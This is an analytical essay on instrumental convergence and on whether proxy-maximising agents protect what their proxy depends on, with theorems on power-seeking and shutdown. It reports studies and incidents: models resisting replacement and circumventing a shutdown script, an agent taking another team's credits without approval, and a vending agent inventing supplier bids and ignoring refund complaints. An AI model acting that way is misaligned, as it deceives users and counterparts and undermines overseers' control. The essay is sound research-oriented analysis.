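# Does an agent that overvalues a proxy protect what the proxy depends on? The instrumental-convergence argument and where it fails

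## Proxies, overvaluation and background conditions

A firm run purely for profit depends on many things other than profit. It needs customers who can pay and want to buy. Its suppliers will not ship goods on credit unless courts enforce contracts. Its profit is held in some currency and becomes worthless if that currency collapses. The owners may care about none of these things for their own sake, but they still seem to have a reason to protect them all, because without them they would make no profit.

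The same thought applies beyond firms. People often greatly overvalue one narrow quantity and pursue it, or build a machine to pursue it. If that quantity depends on other things people value, does pursuing it single-mindedly protect those things too?

The question has recently come up in a very literal form with software agents. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500 and is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. But it still has to deal with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, unhappy customers who want refunds, and a daily fee of $2. If it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. GPT-6 Astra, at the top of the leaderboard, finishes with about $15,500 on average. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses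 and run them for profit in the real world. Of the fifteen businesses on display, ten have sold nothing and all have lost money.

### Ends, means and measures

An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes "ultimate" from "instrumental" aims in the same way in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and remarks that being rich is an ultimate aim only for misers.

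An agent's instrumental goals change with its beliefs about what leads to what. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). Someone pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they take the keys back out and order a chocolate pizza. They don't need to be argued out of caring about the keys, because the keys mattered only as a way to get chocolate. The profit-only firm likewise cares about its customers only as a means to profit.

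A background condition is something that must hold for the quantity to keep being produced. Paying customers are a background condition of profit, and a breeding stock of fish is one of next year's catch. For the agent, a background condition has only instrumental value. It may also matter to other people for its own sake, as customers may because they are people. *Intrinsic values*, a philosophy teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, states that one object can have both instrumental and intrinsic value.

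A proxy is a narrow quantity that an agent pursues in place of the fuller thing that people care about. True utility is how good an outcome is by that fuller standard. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples: schools care about education but measure test scores, people who care about their health count their steps, and universities that want good research count citations. Neth grants that proxies can be useful, because the true standard is often too complicated to measure or write down.

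Reinforcement learning trains agents by numerical reward. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, such as the day's rise in the vending machine's bank balance. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) defines it as a function from each state of the world to a probability for each available action. For example, one part of a policy might be "when fewer than twenty cans remain, always reorder". Training pushes the agent towards policies that collect more reward. A discount rate measures how much less an agent values later gains than present ones. At 10 percent a year, $110 in a year is worth as much to the agent as $100 today.

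### What it means to value something too highly

People who complain that a firm "cares too much about profit" could have any of three faults in mind.

A proxy may give one value too much weight. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a traffic planner whose true standard combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which keeps carbon emissions down. A proxy that penalises acceleration too lightly still includes both values, but it gives short commutes too much weight. Such errors are sometimes harmless. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards, four of them with wrong weights. When they made the agents' neural networks larger, true reward fell in only one of those four cases, a traffic task with too small a penalty for changing lanes. In an Atari game with too small a penalty for jerky movement, larger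 networks did not lower true reward, but longer training eventually did.

A proxy may also omit a value entirely. In an epidemic simulation from the same experiments, the agent set the level of social distancing rules, and its reward covered public health and the economy but not political cost. The larger networks learned to tighten the rules early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. This policy did very well by the proxy, but it imposed strict rules when the public could see little sign of infection. These agents did worse by the true reward, which counted the political cost. Omitting a value is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A large enough loss can still change the agent's choice if the value has a small weight, but not if the weight is zero. Neth discusses a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a maximiser pushes every omitted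 feature to its lowest possible level.

Finally, an agent may treat a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may dislike vegetables and eat them only for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when it should have looked for healthier ice cream. In their formal model, even a slight confusion of this kind can produce the worst possible policy. Parfit's miser makes the same mistake about money. So does anyone who gives all the weight to what Neth calls a correlated proxy, a quantity that nobody values in itself but that tends to move with something people do value.

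Profit can have all three faults at once. Most owners want it for what it buys, it leaves out nearly everything about the people it comes from, and a firm that recognises other values may still give profit too much weight relative to them.

### Why a bigger weight on a sole goal changes nothing

An agent obsessed with profit behaves identically to one that merely wants profit, if profit is the only thing either of them wants.

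Yudkowsky's small model of choice shows why. An agent calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the probability of each outcome given that action by the outcome's utility, then adding the results. It takes the action with the highest expected utility. In his example, the only outcomes are that a sister lives, which is worth 1, or dies, which is worth 0. She survives her pneumonia with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, and these are also the expected utilities of the two actions. If her life is worth 10 instead, the expected utilities become 9 and 3, and the agent still gives her penicillin. In general, for any positive number w, w times P(a) is greater than w times P(b) exactly when P(a) is greater than P(b).

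Adding a constant to every outcome's utility makes no difference either. As Neth explains, decision theorists therefore treat u and au + b as the same utility function when a is positive. Marklund and colleagues rely on the same fact when they compare reward functions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses a related idea for language models, defining a proxy reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the options. Multiplying a proxy reward by ten preserves its ranking, so it cannot make the proxy misspecified in this sense.

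The weight an agent gives to one thing affects its choices only once it values a second thing. For example, a factory can dump its waste in a river or treat it, and we can score each plan for profit and for the state of the river, using invented numbers.

| Plan | Profit | River | Total, profit × 1 | Total, profit × 10 | Profit alone, × 1 | Profit alone, × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump the waste | 100 | 50 | 150 | 1,050 | 100 | 1,000 |
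| Treat the waste | 80 | 90 | 170 | 890 | 80 | 800 |

An owner who gives both equal weight treats the waste. If the owner gives profit ten times the weight, they dump it, and the switch from treating to dumping comes at twice the weight. An owner who cares only about profit dumps the waste whatever weight profit gets.

An agent with a single goal cannot overweight that goal by its own standard, because it has nothing to weigh the goal against. Other people can say that a profit-only firm overweights profit, meaning that its choices differ from those that would maximize true utility. The firm's treatment of its customers therefore depends on how much profit they bring in compared with its alternatives, not on how strongly it wants profit.

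Some apparent exceptions involve a second value. A manager who works harder after the bonus is multiplied by ten must also care about leisure, or the manager would already have been working as hard as possible. But even an agent with one goal can give too much weight to the present relative to the future. A firm that values every year's profit ten times as much will make the same choices as before, but if it does this only for this year's profit, it will give up a good deal of later profit to earn more now. A high discount rate has this effect.

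### Self-defeat by the agent's own standard

Conduct is self-defeating when it leaves the agent with less of the quantity it pursues than it could have had. Suppose a firm saves money on refrigeration, sells spoiled food and permanently loses its customers. Its conduct is self-defeating if its total profit ends up lower than it would have been otherwise. If its total profit ends up higher, the firm has harmed its customers but done well by its own standard.

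The two are easy to confuse because people get hurt in both cases. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record in the vending simulation with an average balance of $11,182, while making up supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The record balance is poor evidence that this behavior was self-defeating, though the model might have earned still more by paying the refunds. Permanently losing a customer also costs it nothing after the simulated year ends.

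Parfit defines self-defeat more exactly. A theory T that gives people aims is directly individually self-defeating if a person who successfully follows it is certain, by doing so, to achieve his own T-given aims less well than if he had not. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself can never be self-defeating in this way, because following it successfully means choosing, from all the acts open to him, the one that is best for him. The argument also applies to a series of acts, provided the aim stays the same throughout. It holds equally well if the aim is total profit over the life of the firm instead of self-interest.

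A lone profit-maximiser with a steady aim can therefore defeat itself only in some less direct way, such as by making mistakes. Parfit mentions a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and is often caught, and blames the thief's incompetence. Robert Merrihew Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, thinks this is too quick a judgment, because it is hard to know what will be best for oneself, and a moral code might guide people to their own good more reliably than their own judgment does. Similarly, a firm may earn more over the years by following the rule "never cheat a customer" than by making a fresh calculation about each customer.

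The agent's character can also leave it worse off even when it never chooses badly. Parfit's example is a driver stranded in the desert at midnight, who offers a stranger a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The driver never does anything that will be worse for himself, so once home he would keep the money. He cannot lie convincingly, so the stranger realises this and drives off. Parfit calls a theory indirectly individually self-defeating when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives achieves them less well on the whole. He denies that this refutes the theory of self-interest, since by that theory the driver should become trustworthy if he could. Adams replies that it ought to count against a theory of rationality if the disposition it rates most rational serves people badly. The dispute hardly matters for a firm, which will have trouble borrowing either way if lenders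 know that it will break any promise that is no longer profitable.

A theory is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims will be achieved less well than if nobody had. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners are questioned separately. If both confess, each gets ten years, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years more than if both had stayed silent.

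Parfit points out that real two-person cases are rare, since people who deal with each other repeatedly can return favours and punish bad faith. Cases with many people are common, because what one person does hardly affects what most of the others do. One of his examples is fishermen on an overfished sea. Each does better by catching more, whatever the rest do, but all do worse if all catch more. They all depend on the fish, and none is making a mistake, because if one crew holds back, other crews catch most of the fish it leaves. Needing a background condition therefore does not always give an agent a reason to preserve it, even when the agent sees the need clearly.

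Parfit finds the same structure within a single life. Someone who always does what best achieves his present aims, and cares little about his further future, achieves less over time. Parfit's own example is his untidiness. Not wasting energy on being tidy suited his aims every time, but it meant that he later got less done. The same happens to a fisherman who has the sea to himself and each year wants only that year's catch. Every year he takes as much of the stock as he can, and within a few years he is landing less than he would have with some restraint at the start.

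## Instrumental convergence: the thesis, the theorems and the objections

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. A fishing crew, a bank and the software that runs a vending machine all have to stay in operation to achieve their goals, and all of them can do more with more money. Other needs are less widely shared, such as the fishing crew's need for living fish.

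Most of the dispute over this thesis is about whether an agent's need for something implies that the agent will protect it. Anyone who expects a firm that cares only about profit to protect its customers makes the same inference about a more specific need.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claim

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to protect themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources such as computing power, whatever they were designed to do. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) explains the reasoning with a system that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If the system expects there to be fewer paperclips if it no longer exists, it has a reason to survive. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips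 with a different one, though philosophers dispute that step. And it has a reason to gather resources, because it can use almost any matter or energy to make paperclips.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some instrumental values would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include preserving itself, protecting its goals from change, improving its thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. He combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If both are true, we can predict something about what a very intelligent machine will do without knowing its final goal.

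Philosophers used arguments of this form long before anyone applied them to AI, and usually reached optimistic conclusions. Sharadin gives several examples in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common reading of Kant, people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls thought that people with very different ideas of a good life would all want certain "primary goods", and used this to argue for principles of justice.

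Bostrom rejects the idea that an agent's instrumental reasons to promote human welfare are a safeguard. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, he grants that a machine built to calculate digits of pi might find that promoting human welfare is the best way to calculate more of them. But if it later expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn", because human welfare is only a means for this machine, like the car keys in Yudkowsky's example.

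### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims in the inference Bostrom's sentence makes. The first is that power or money would be useful for many goals. The second is that many agents will pursue power or money. The third, which is much stronger, is that many agents will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, they permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk from AI depend on the third claim, but most statements of instrumental convergence assert only that certain things are useful.

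Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival. Staying switched on may help an agent with one of its goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We therefore can't infer that it will resist shutdown until we know all its goals and how it weighs them.

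This objection is much weaker against an agent with a single goal. A firm that values only profit has no scruples about robbing a bank, so only the risk of getting caught could deter it. Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents so indifferent to everything else, but a pure proxy-maximiser is one by definition.

Even this agent may not pursue everything that is useful to it, because it has to choose among competing means. Loyal customers are useful to the firm, and so is advertising that brings in new ones. If a dollar spent on advertising earns more than a dollar spent on refunds, the firm will spend it on advertising, and it may let loyal customers go even though they are still useful. To predict what a single-minded agent will do, we need to know its best available plan. The formal work on instrumental convergence is an attempt to establish general facts about best plans.

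### A model in which the agent takes what it can use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the world as a set of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions are available only if the agent has put certain resources into the region, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the plan with the highest total.

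Suppose an agent's utility doesn't depend on what state a particular region ends up in. Suppose also that some plan for extracting resources from the region yields at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels return the energy that went into making them, and that the extracted resources would let the agent achieve more utility elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan extracts something from the region, because a plan that leaves the region alone can do no better elsewhere than the best result possible without its resources, and by assumption the extraction plan beats that result.

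The result extends to an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. The agent will draw resources from the region if doing so raises its utility elsewhere by more than Δ. For example, a firm might earn 100 without touching the marsh next door and 110 by draining it. If the marsh's state can change the firm's utility by at most 5, every optimal plan takes something from the marsh. If it can change the firm's utility by up to 20, we can't draw that conclusion from the theorem.

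Benson-Tilsen and Soares work through a toy example in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, and gives each region a weight. It can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. If one region has a weight of zero and the others contain enough zeros to flip, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of its bits. If the weight is positive, the agent still burns the region's bits or sets them to 1, with at most one exception. Either way, anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern would lose it.

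Bostrom's examples show that instrumental goals are useful, and in this model agents also pursue them, to an extreme. But this result depends on agents that maximise a total, plan perfectly and give little or no weight to the regions where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can maximise so perfectly, and that the model handles survival awkwardly because the agent stands outside the world it acts on. Their toy example also has no renewable resource like a fish stock, since burnt bits never grow back and the agent has no reason to leave some for later. The general model does allow a region to keep yielding resources as long as it stays in the right state.

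They also use the model to answer Waser (2008), who argued that intelligent machines will behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent trades with the inhabitants of a region as long as trade brings in more than force would, which depends on how powerful the agent is compared with them.

### Counting the places where a reward could be

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked which policies are best across many reward functions, and found that policies that keep options open are best more often.

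An agent at a starting point can enter a corridor or a hub. The corridor leads to one end state, a dead end, while the hub lets the agent choose among three end states, A, B and C. The agent can never leave an end state. One of the four end states gives a reward of 1 at every step, and everything else gives nothing. The best policy is to enter the hub if the reward is in A, B or C, and the corridor if it is in the dead end, so the hub is the better choice in three of the four placements. The proportion is the same if the four end states give four different rewards, because the highest reward lies beyond the hub in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements.

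Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the best future reward the agent could get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If the four placements are equally likely, the hub has a power of 3/4 and the corridor 1/4.

Thorstad's simplified version of the general theorem compares the futures that two moves open up. A future records how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less if the agent discounts the future. Suppose the agent can reach the states beyond each move only by making that move. Suppose also that, after we swap the names of some pairs of states, the first move's futures include all of the second's. Then, whatever rewards we first assign to the states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards make the first move optimal as make the second optimal, at any discount rate. In the small case, we swap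 "corridor" with "hub" and "dead end" with "A".

This works only if the two routes are equally long. Without the corridor, the dead end is one step from the start. Suppose it gives a reward of 9 per step, while A gives 10 per step but starts a step later. An agent that values each step's reward at 80 percent of the previous step's will compare 9 with 0.8 × 10 = 8 and choose the dead end.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to shutdown. Models of this kind usually represent a shut-down agent as stuck in one state forever, so under most arrangements of the rewards the agent does better by staying on. They conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that agents who care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The theorem supports the claim that optimal agents tend to keep their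 options open, but it doesn't establish this conjecture.

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replace the dead end in the small case with a closed room of ten states, and in each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Ten of the thirteen places for the reward are now in the room, so most reward functions favour going in and never coming out. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to avoid, because we can build the room. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that ten ways of counting sheep are hardly better than one, then we can't predict that agents will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

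He adds that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the values it is likely to have, because neither training nor upbringing picks values by shuffling them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can describe someone with these two numbers swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

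If we know what an agent wants, however, we don't have to count arrangements. A vending agent that wants only a higher bank balance earns nothing after it shuts down, so shutdown is bad by its standard unless the agent is losing money.

### How much follows when we know almost nothing about the goal

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical than Turner and colleagues about how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its desires. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), he places three constraints on what we may assume about those desires and finds that few convergent instrumental goals remain. According to Thorstad, Gallow does find some tendency for agents to preserve their options. But Gallow argues that this need not bring them into conflict with people, since a world without people gives an agent fewer others to interact with and may reduce its options. He also suspects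 that some claims about power are true by definition. For example, power is useful by definition if the word means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to show that the thesis still amounts to more than a definition. His agent faces a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about its utilities. Tarsney assumes that it is as likely to prefer one outcome as another, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that it almost certainly cares which outcome occurs. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about from there. An agent has more power when this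 set is wider.

Suppose the agent must choose between two sets of lotteries, and one contains everything in the other and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends past the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can slightly improve on anything in the smaller set, it chooses the larger set with probability 1. Having more money or energy may come close to this. Survival usually fits too, because a dead agent has only one lottery, which a living agent can usually get by doing nothing.

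He answers the charge of triviality by arguing that the theorems predict sacrifices. An agent will accept a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes to reach a position that is better in every direction.

Real choices rarely have this form, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney can rank some of these choices by relabeling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with states, but he also proves that no ranking covers them all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with every outcome except one prefers the first position, because its chance of an acceptable outcome is 1 there and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only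 one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know more about the distribution its utilities are drawn from.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because it is at least as good as any other position for every agent. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, and much less so about agents surrounded by rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if each person in a group of friends would accept whatever pizza another suggested, everyone has absolute power over the toppings.

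The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the agent's goals are random. Developers choose what to train for, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that their systems will have anything like random goals. A trained system might be averse to seeking power. His theorems describe what to expect from an agent whose goals are unknown, but someone who builds a machine to maximise profit or a test score knows, at least roughly, what it is for.

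### A stick of gum and the digits of pi

Sharadin disputes the claim that extreme amounts of resources are useful for almost any goal. He thinks it sounds right only because people leave out half of the comparison.

On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be doing nothing, because sometimes doing nothing is the best plan. A job applicant who is certain to get the post as long as he doesn't write to anyone promotes his goal by doing nothing. After considering other baselines, Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. Some statements that sound alarming are therefore harmless. For example, almost whatever Brett wants, he will do better by eating people than by eating poison, but this is no reason to fear him unless those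 are his only options.

Sharadin applies the same test to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an agent will rarely face that choice, and we could ensure this by giving every agent a basic income. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but it has no advantage for many goals. If Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner store, a million dollars is no better than one dollar. If someone wants to be middle class, a fortune is a hindrance. He reaches the same result on an account where an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. For example, if an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which it is richer is no closer to one in which it has counted them.

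Goals that are never finished are harder for Sharadin to answer. A machine calculating digits of pi can always use another computer. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this, and that having vast resources is different from trying to get them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them, because trying to get that much is harder than trying to get a modest amount and can fail in worse ways.

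The first reply does little to reassure us about proxies, because profit, catches and citation counts have no natural stopping point. An agent that maximises one of them has an open-ended goal even if such goals are rare among all possible goals. The second reply is better. A firm that tries to take over its whole industry may go bankrupt, so a firm that only wants profit has reason to be careful. But Sharadin's own reluctance to chase millions probably also reflects other things he would like to do with his time, and the firm has no other aims. Its caution depends only on the odds of success, which improve as it grows more capable. His argument therefore works best for agents that are weak or have enough, and worst for a powerful agent whose proxy can always go higher.

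### Do trained language models act on instrumental reasons?

All these arguments concern ideal agents. Developers train language models first to imitate text and then to give answers that people or programs rate highly, and it isn't obvious that the trained models reason from ends to means as the theorems assume. Three groups of researchers tested whether they do in 2026. One looked at what models say about their own replacement, another at what they write at different stages of training, and the third at what they do when a forbidden shortcut would help them finish a job.

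*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 generated scenarios in which an organisation must decide whether to replace one AI system with another. The newer system always has a higher average test score, by up to five percentage points. Each model answered each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model can reasonably support or reject the upgrade, provided it gives the same answer in both roles. The paper reports how often each model rejected the upgrade as the old system but recommended it as the new one.

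Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning, with GPT-5.2 at 61.3 percent. In the role of the old system, models often brought up switching costs the scenario had not mentioned, and in the other role they dismissed such costs. They reversed themselves most often when the difference in performance was small.

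This is good evidence that the assigned role affects the answer, but weak evidence of instrumental reasoning. A system that wants its task done well has an instrumental reason to step aside for a replacement that would do it better. A model that argues for whichever system it has been told it is may just be playing the part. The effect of extra reasoning also fits role-playing. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly reversed itself in 76.6 percent of scenarios, while the version that reasons first did so in 33.2 percent. If careful reasoning about means and ends produced the bias, more reasoning should not have cut the rate by more than half.

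Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied how such behaviour changes during training, using 16 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think from successive training stages. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. Each version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed instrumental behaviour.

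The power-seeking rate was 25.0 percent after the example answers and 38.2 percent after the pairs. It rose to 46.1 percent early in the reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end. If optimising for a reward made models more inclined to seek power, the rate should have risen throughout this last stage. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 percent after the example answers to 22.4 percent at the end, though the researchers did not test the versions in between. The exact figures are uncertain because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of answers at the peak, though they agreed on 88 percent at the end.

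The decline is consistent with the theorems, under which an agent will seek resources when they help with its goal. Extra money or a longer life does not help a model solve a maths problem. The test also records only what a model writes, and the later versions may merely have become less likely to write such things.

Shutdown experiments come closer to action. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and answered more problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then explained to three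 leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. The models had apparently treated the script as an obstacle to the work, which is a sort of instrumental reason to resist, but most of them stopped resisting when they understood that people wanted the shutdown.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the clearest evidence because it varied how useful the shortcut was. It gave ten models seven realistic office jobs on a computer. In one, the model has to keep a cloud service from slowing down when the service's budget runs short. It can scale the service back and request more money, or it can move credits from another team's account without the required approval. In another, the model has to save a training run that is about to end, and it could do so by disabling the cost controls. Each job came in eight versions,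 and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. In two further versions, where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8 percent of runs when it helped with the job and about 0.5 percent when it did not. This is roughly what we would expect if models took the shortcut as a means of doing the job, and it is hard to explain as a general taste for money or control. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the model had tried the official route first.

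The experiment shows means-end behaviour within a single job, but not that models with many different goals converge on the same means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no sign of coherent long-term planning against users. Even with the official route blocked, the models did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and they usually failed the job as a result. In the cloud-service job, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both faced a shortfall they had no authorised way to cover. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

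## The argument that a proxy-maximiser will protect what it needs

Suppose a brewer wants only to brew as much beer as possible over the years, and gets all their water from one spring. The brewer doesn't value the spring for its own sake, but can't brew without clean water, so we would expect them to keep the spring clean. We can call this the preservation argument: an agent that maximises a proxy will protect the proxy's background conditions because it needs them.

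To judge this argument, we need to know what has to be true of the brewery and its spring for the conclusion to follow.

### Six premises

1. The quantity depends on the condition. If the spring goes foul, the brewery can't make beer from it.
2. The agent knows this.
3. The agent cares enough about later amounts for the upkeep to be worth its present cost.
4. The agent has no cheaper substitute, such as water piped in from the next valley for less than it costs to look after the spring.
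5. The agent can't raise its measure of the quantity without the condition. A brewery that really pursues the number of barrels in its ledger doesn't need water if it can write in a larger number.
6. The agent's own restraint makes a difference. If farms upstream are going to ruin the spring anyway, the brewery gains nothing by sparing it.

If all six premises hold, and the agent carries out the best plan it can find, it will preserve the condition. Suppose instead that the brewery's best plan lets the spring go foul. From then on the brewery either makes no beer or pays more for water than the upkeep would have cost, and it can't make up the difference by altering the ledger. It could have kept the spring clean, and it would have valued the later beer more than the cost of the upkeep. The brewery therefore had a better plan available and could have known this, so the plan that let the spring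 go foul was not the best it could find.

The argument also helps explain cases where a single-minded agent ruins something its proxy depends on. Either one of the premises is false or the agent has made a mistake. The agent's conduct is self-defeating if it was ignorant or mistaken, but if it had an easily obtained substitute, it may have lost nothing by its own standard.

None of the premises is about how strongly the agent wants its proxy, because the strength of that desire makes no difference when the agent wants nothing else. A brewer who has only one goal gains no extra reason to look after the spring by wanting that goal more.

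The conclusion also applies only to the spring. If the brewery needs all the water, it may fence off the spring, which protects the background condition but harms the villagers who drank there.

### The cake and the restaurant

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, explain why an agent might treat its means with care. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder, so getting cocoa becomes an instrumental goal. The baker can't be reckless in getting it, because broken eggs or a melted oven would make it harder to bake the cake. Getting cocoa therefore comes with an implicit constraint against making the other steps much harder. Baking the cake has no such constraint, so the baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

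Yudkowsky's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* had earlier described the same pattern in a machine that makes paperclips. The machine gathers matter only in ways that still let it turn the matter into paperclips. It builds space probes to gather matter, but only in ways that don't interfere with gathering matter, and so on down to laying rails for a cart of titanium. Yudkowsky argues that any competent agent plans like this all the time, since otherwise it couldn't build a factory or even cross a room without tripping. Good chess programs likewise look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, even when that move gives up the queen.

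Such an agent doesn't need to check every small step against its final goal. According to Yudkowsky, it can lay rails without thinking much about what the titanium is for, as long as none of the options it is considering could do great damage elsewhere. Similarly, a brewery can buy barrels without thinking about the spring, but it has to consider the spring before digging a new cellar nearby.

By the same reasoning, the protection is limited. The baker is careful with the oven only until the cake is done. The constraints also apply only to the agent's means to its terminal goal. Someone who wants profit to support a family won't pursue it in ways that ruin the family, but if profit is the terminal goal, nothing constrains it in this way.

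Wentworth and Lorell's second example covers a longer period. A chef wants only the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that future dishes might need. Other chefs are working on other dishes, so after using some eggs the chef puts the rest back where the others will look for them. Every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. Omohundro argues that such needs give an agent a reason to gather resources for itself. This chef has a reason to leave resources available to the other chefs, and even to clean a counter for them, because their dishes serve the same goal.

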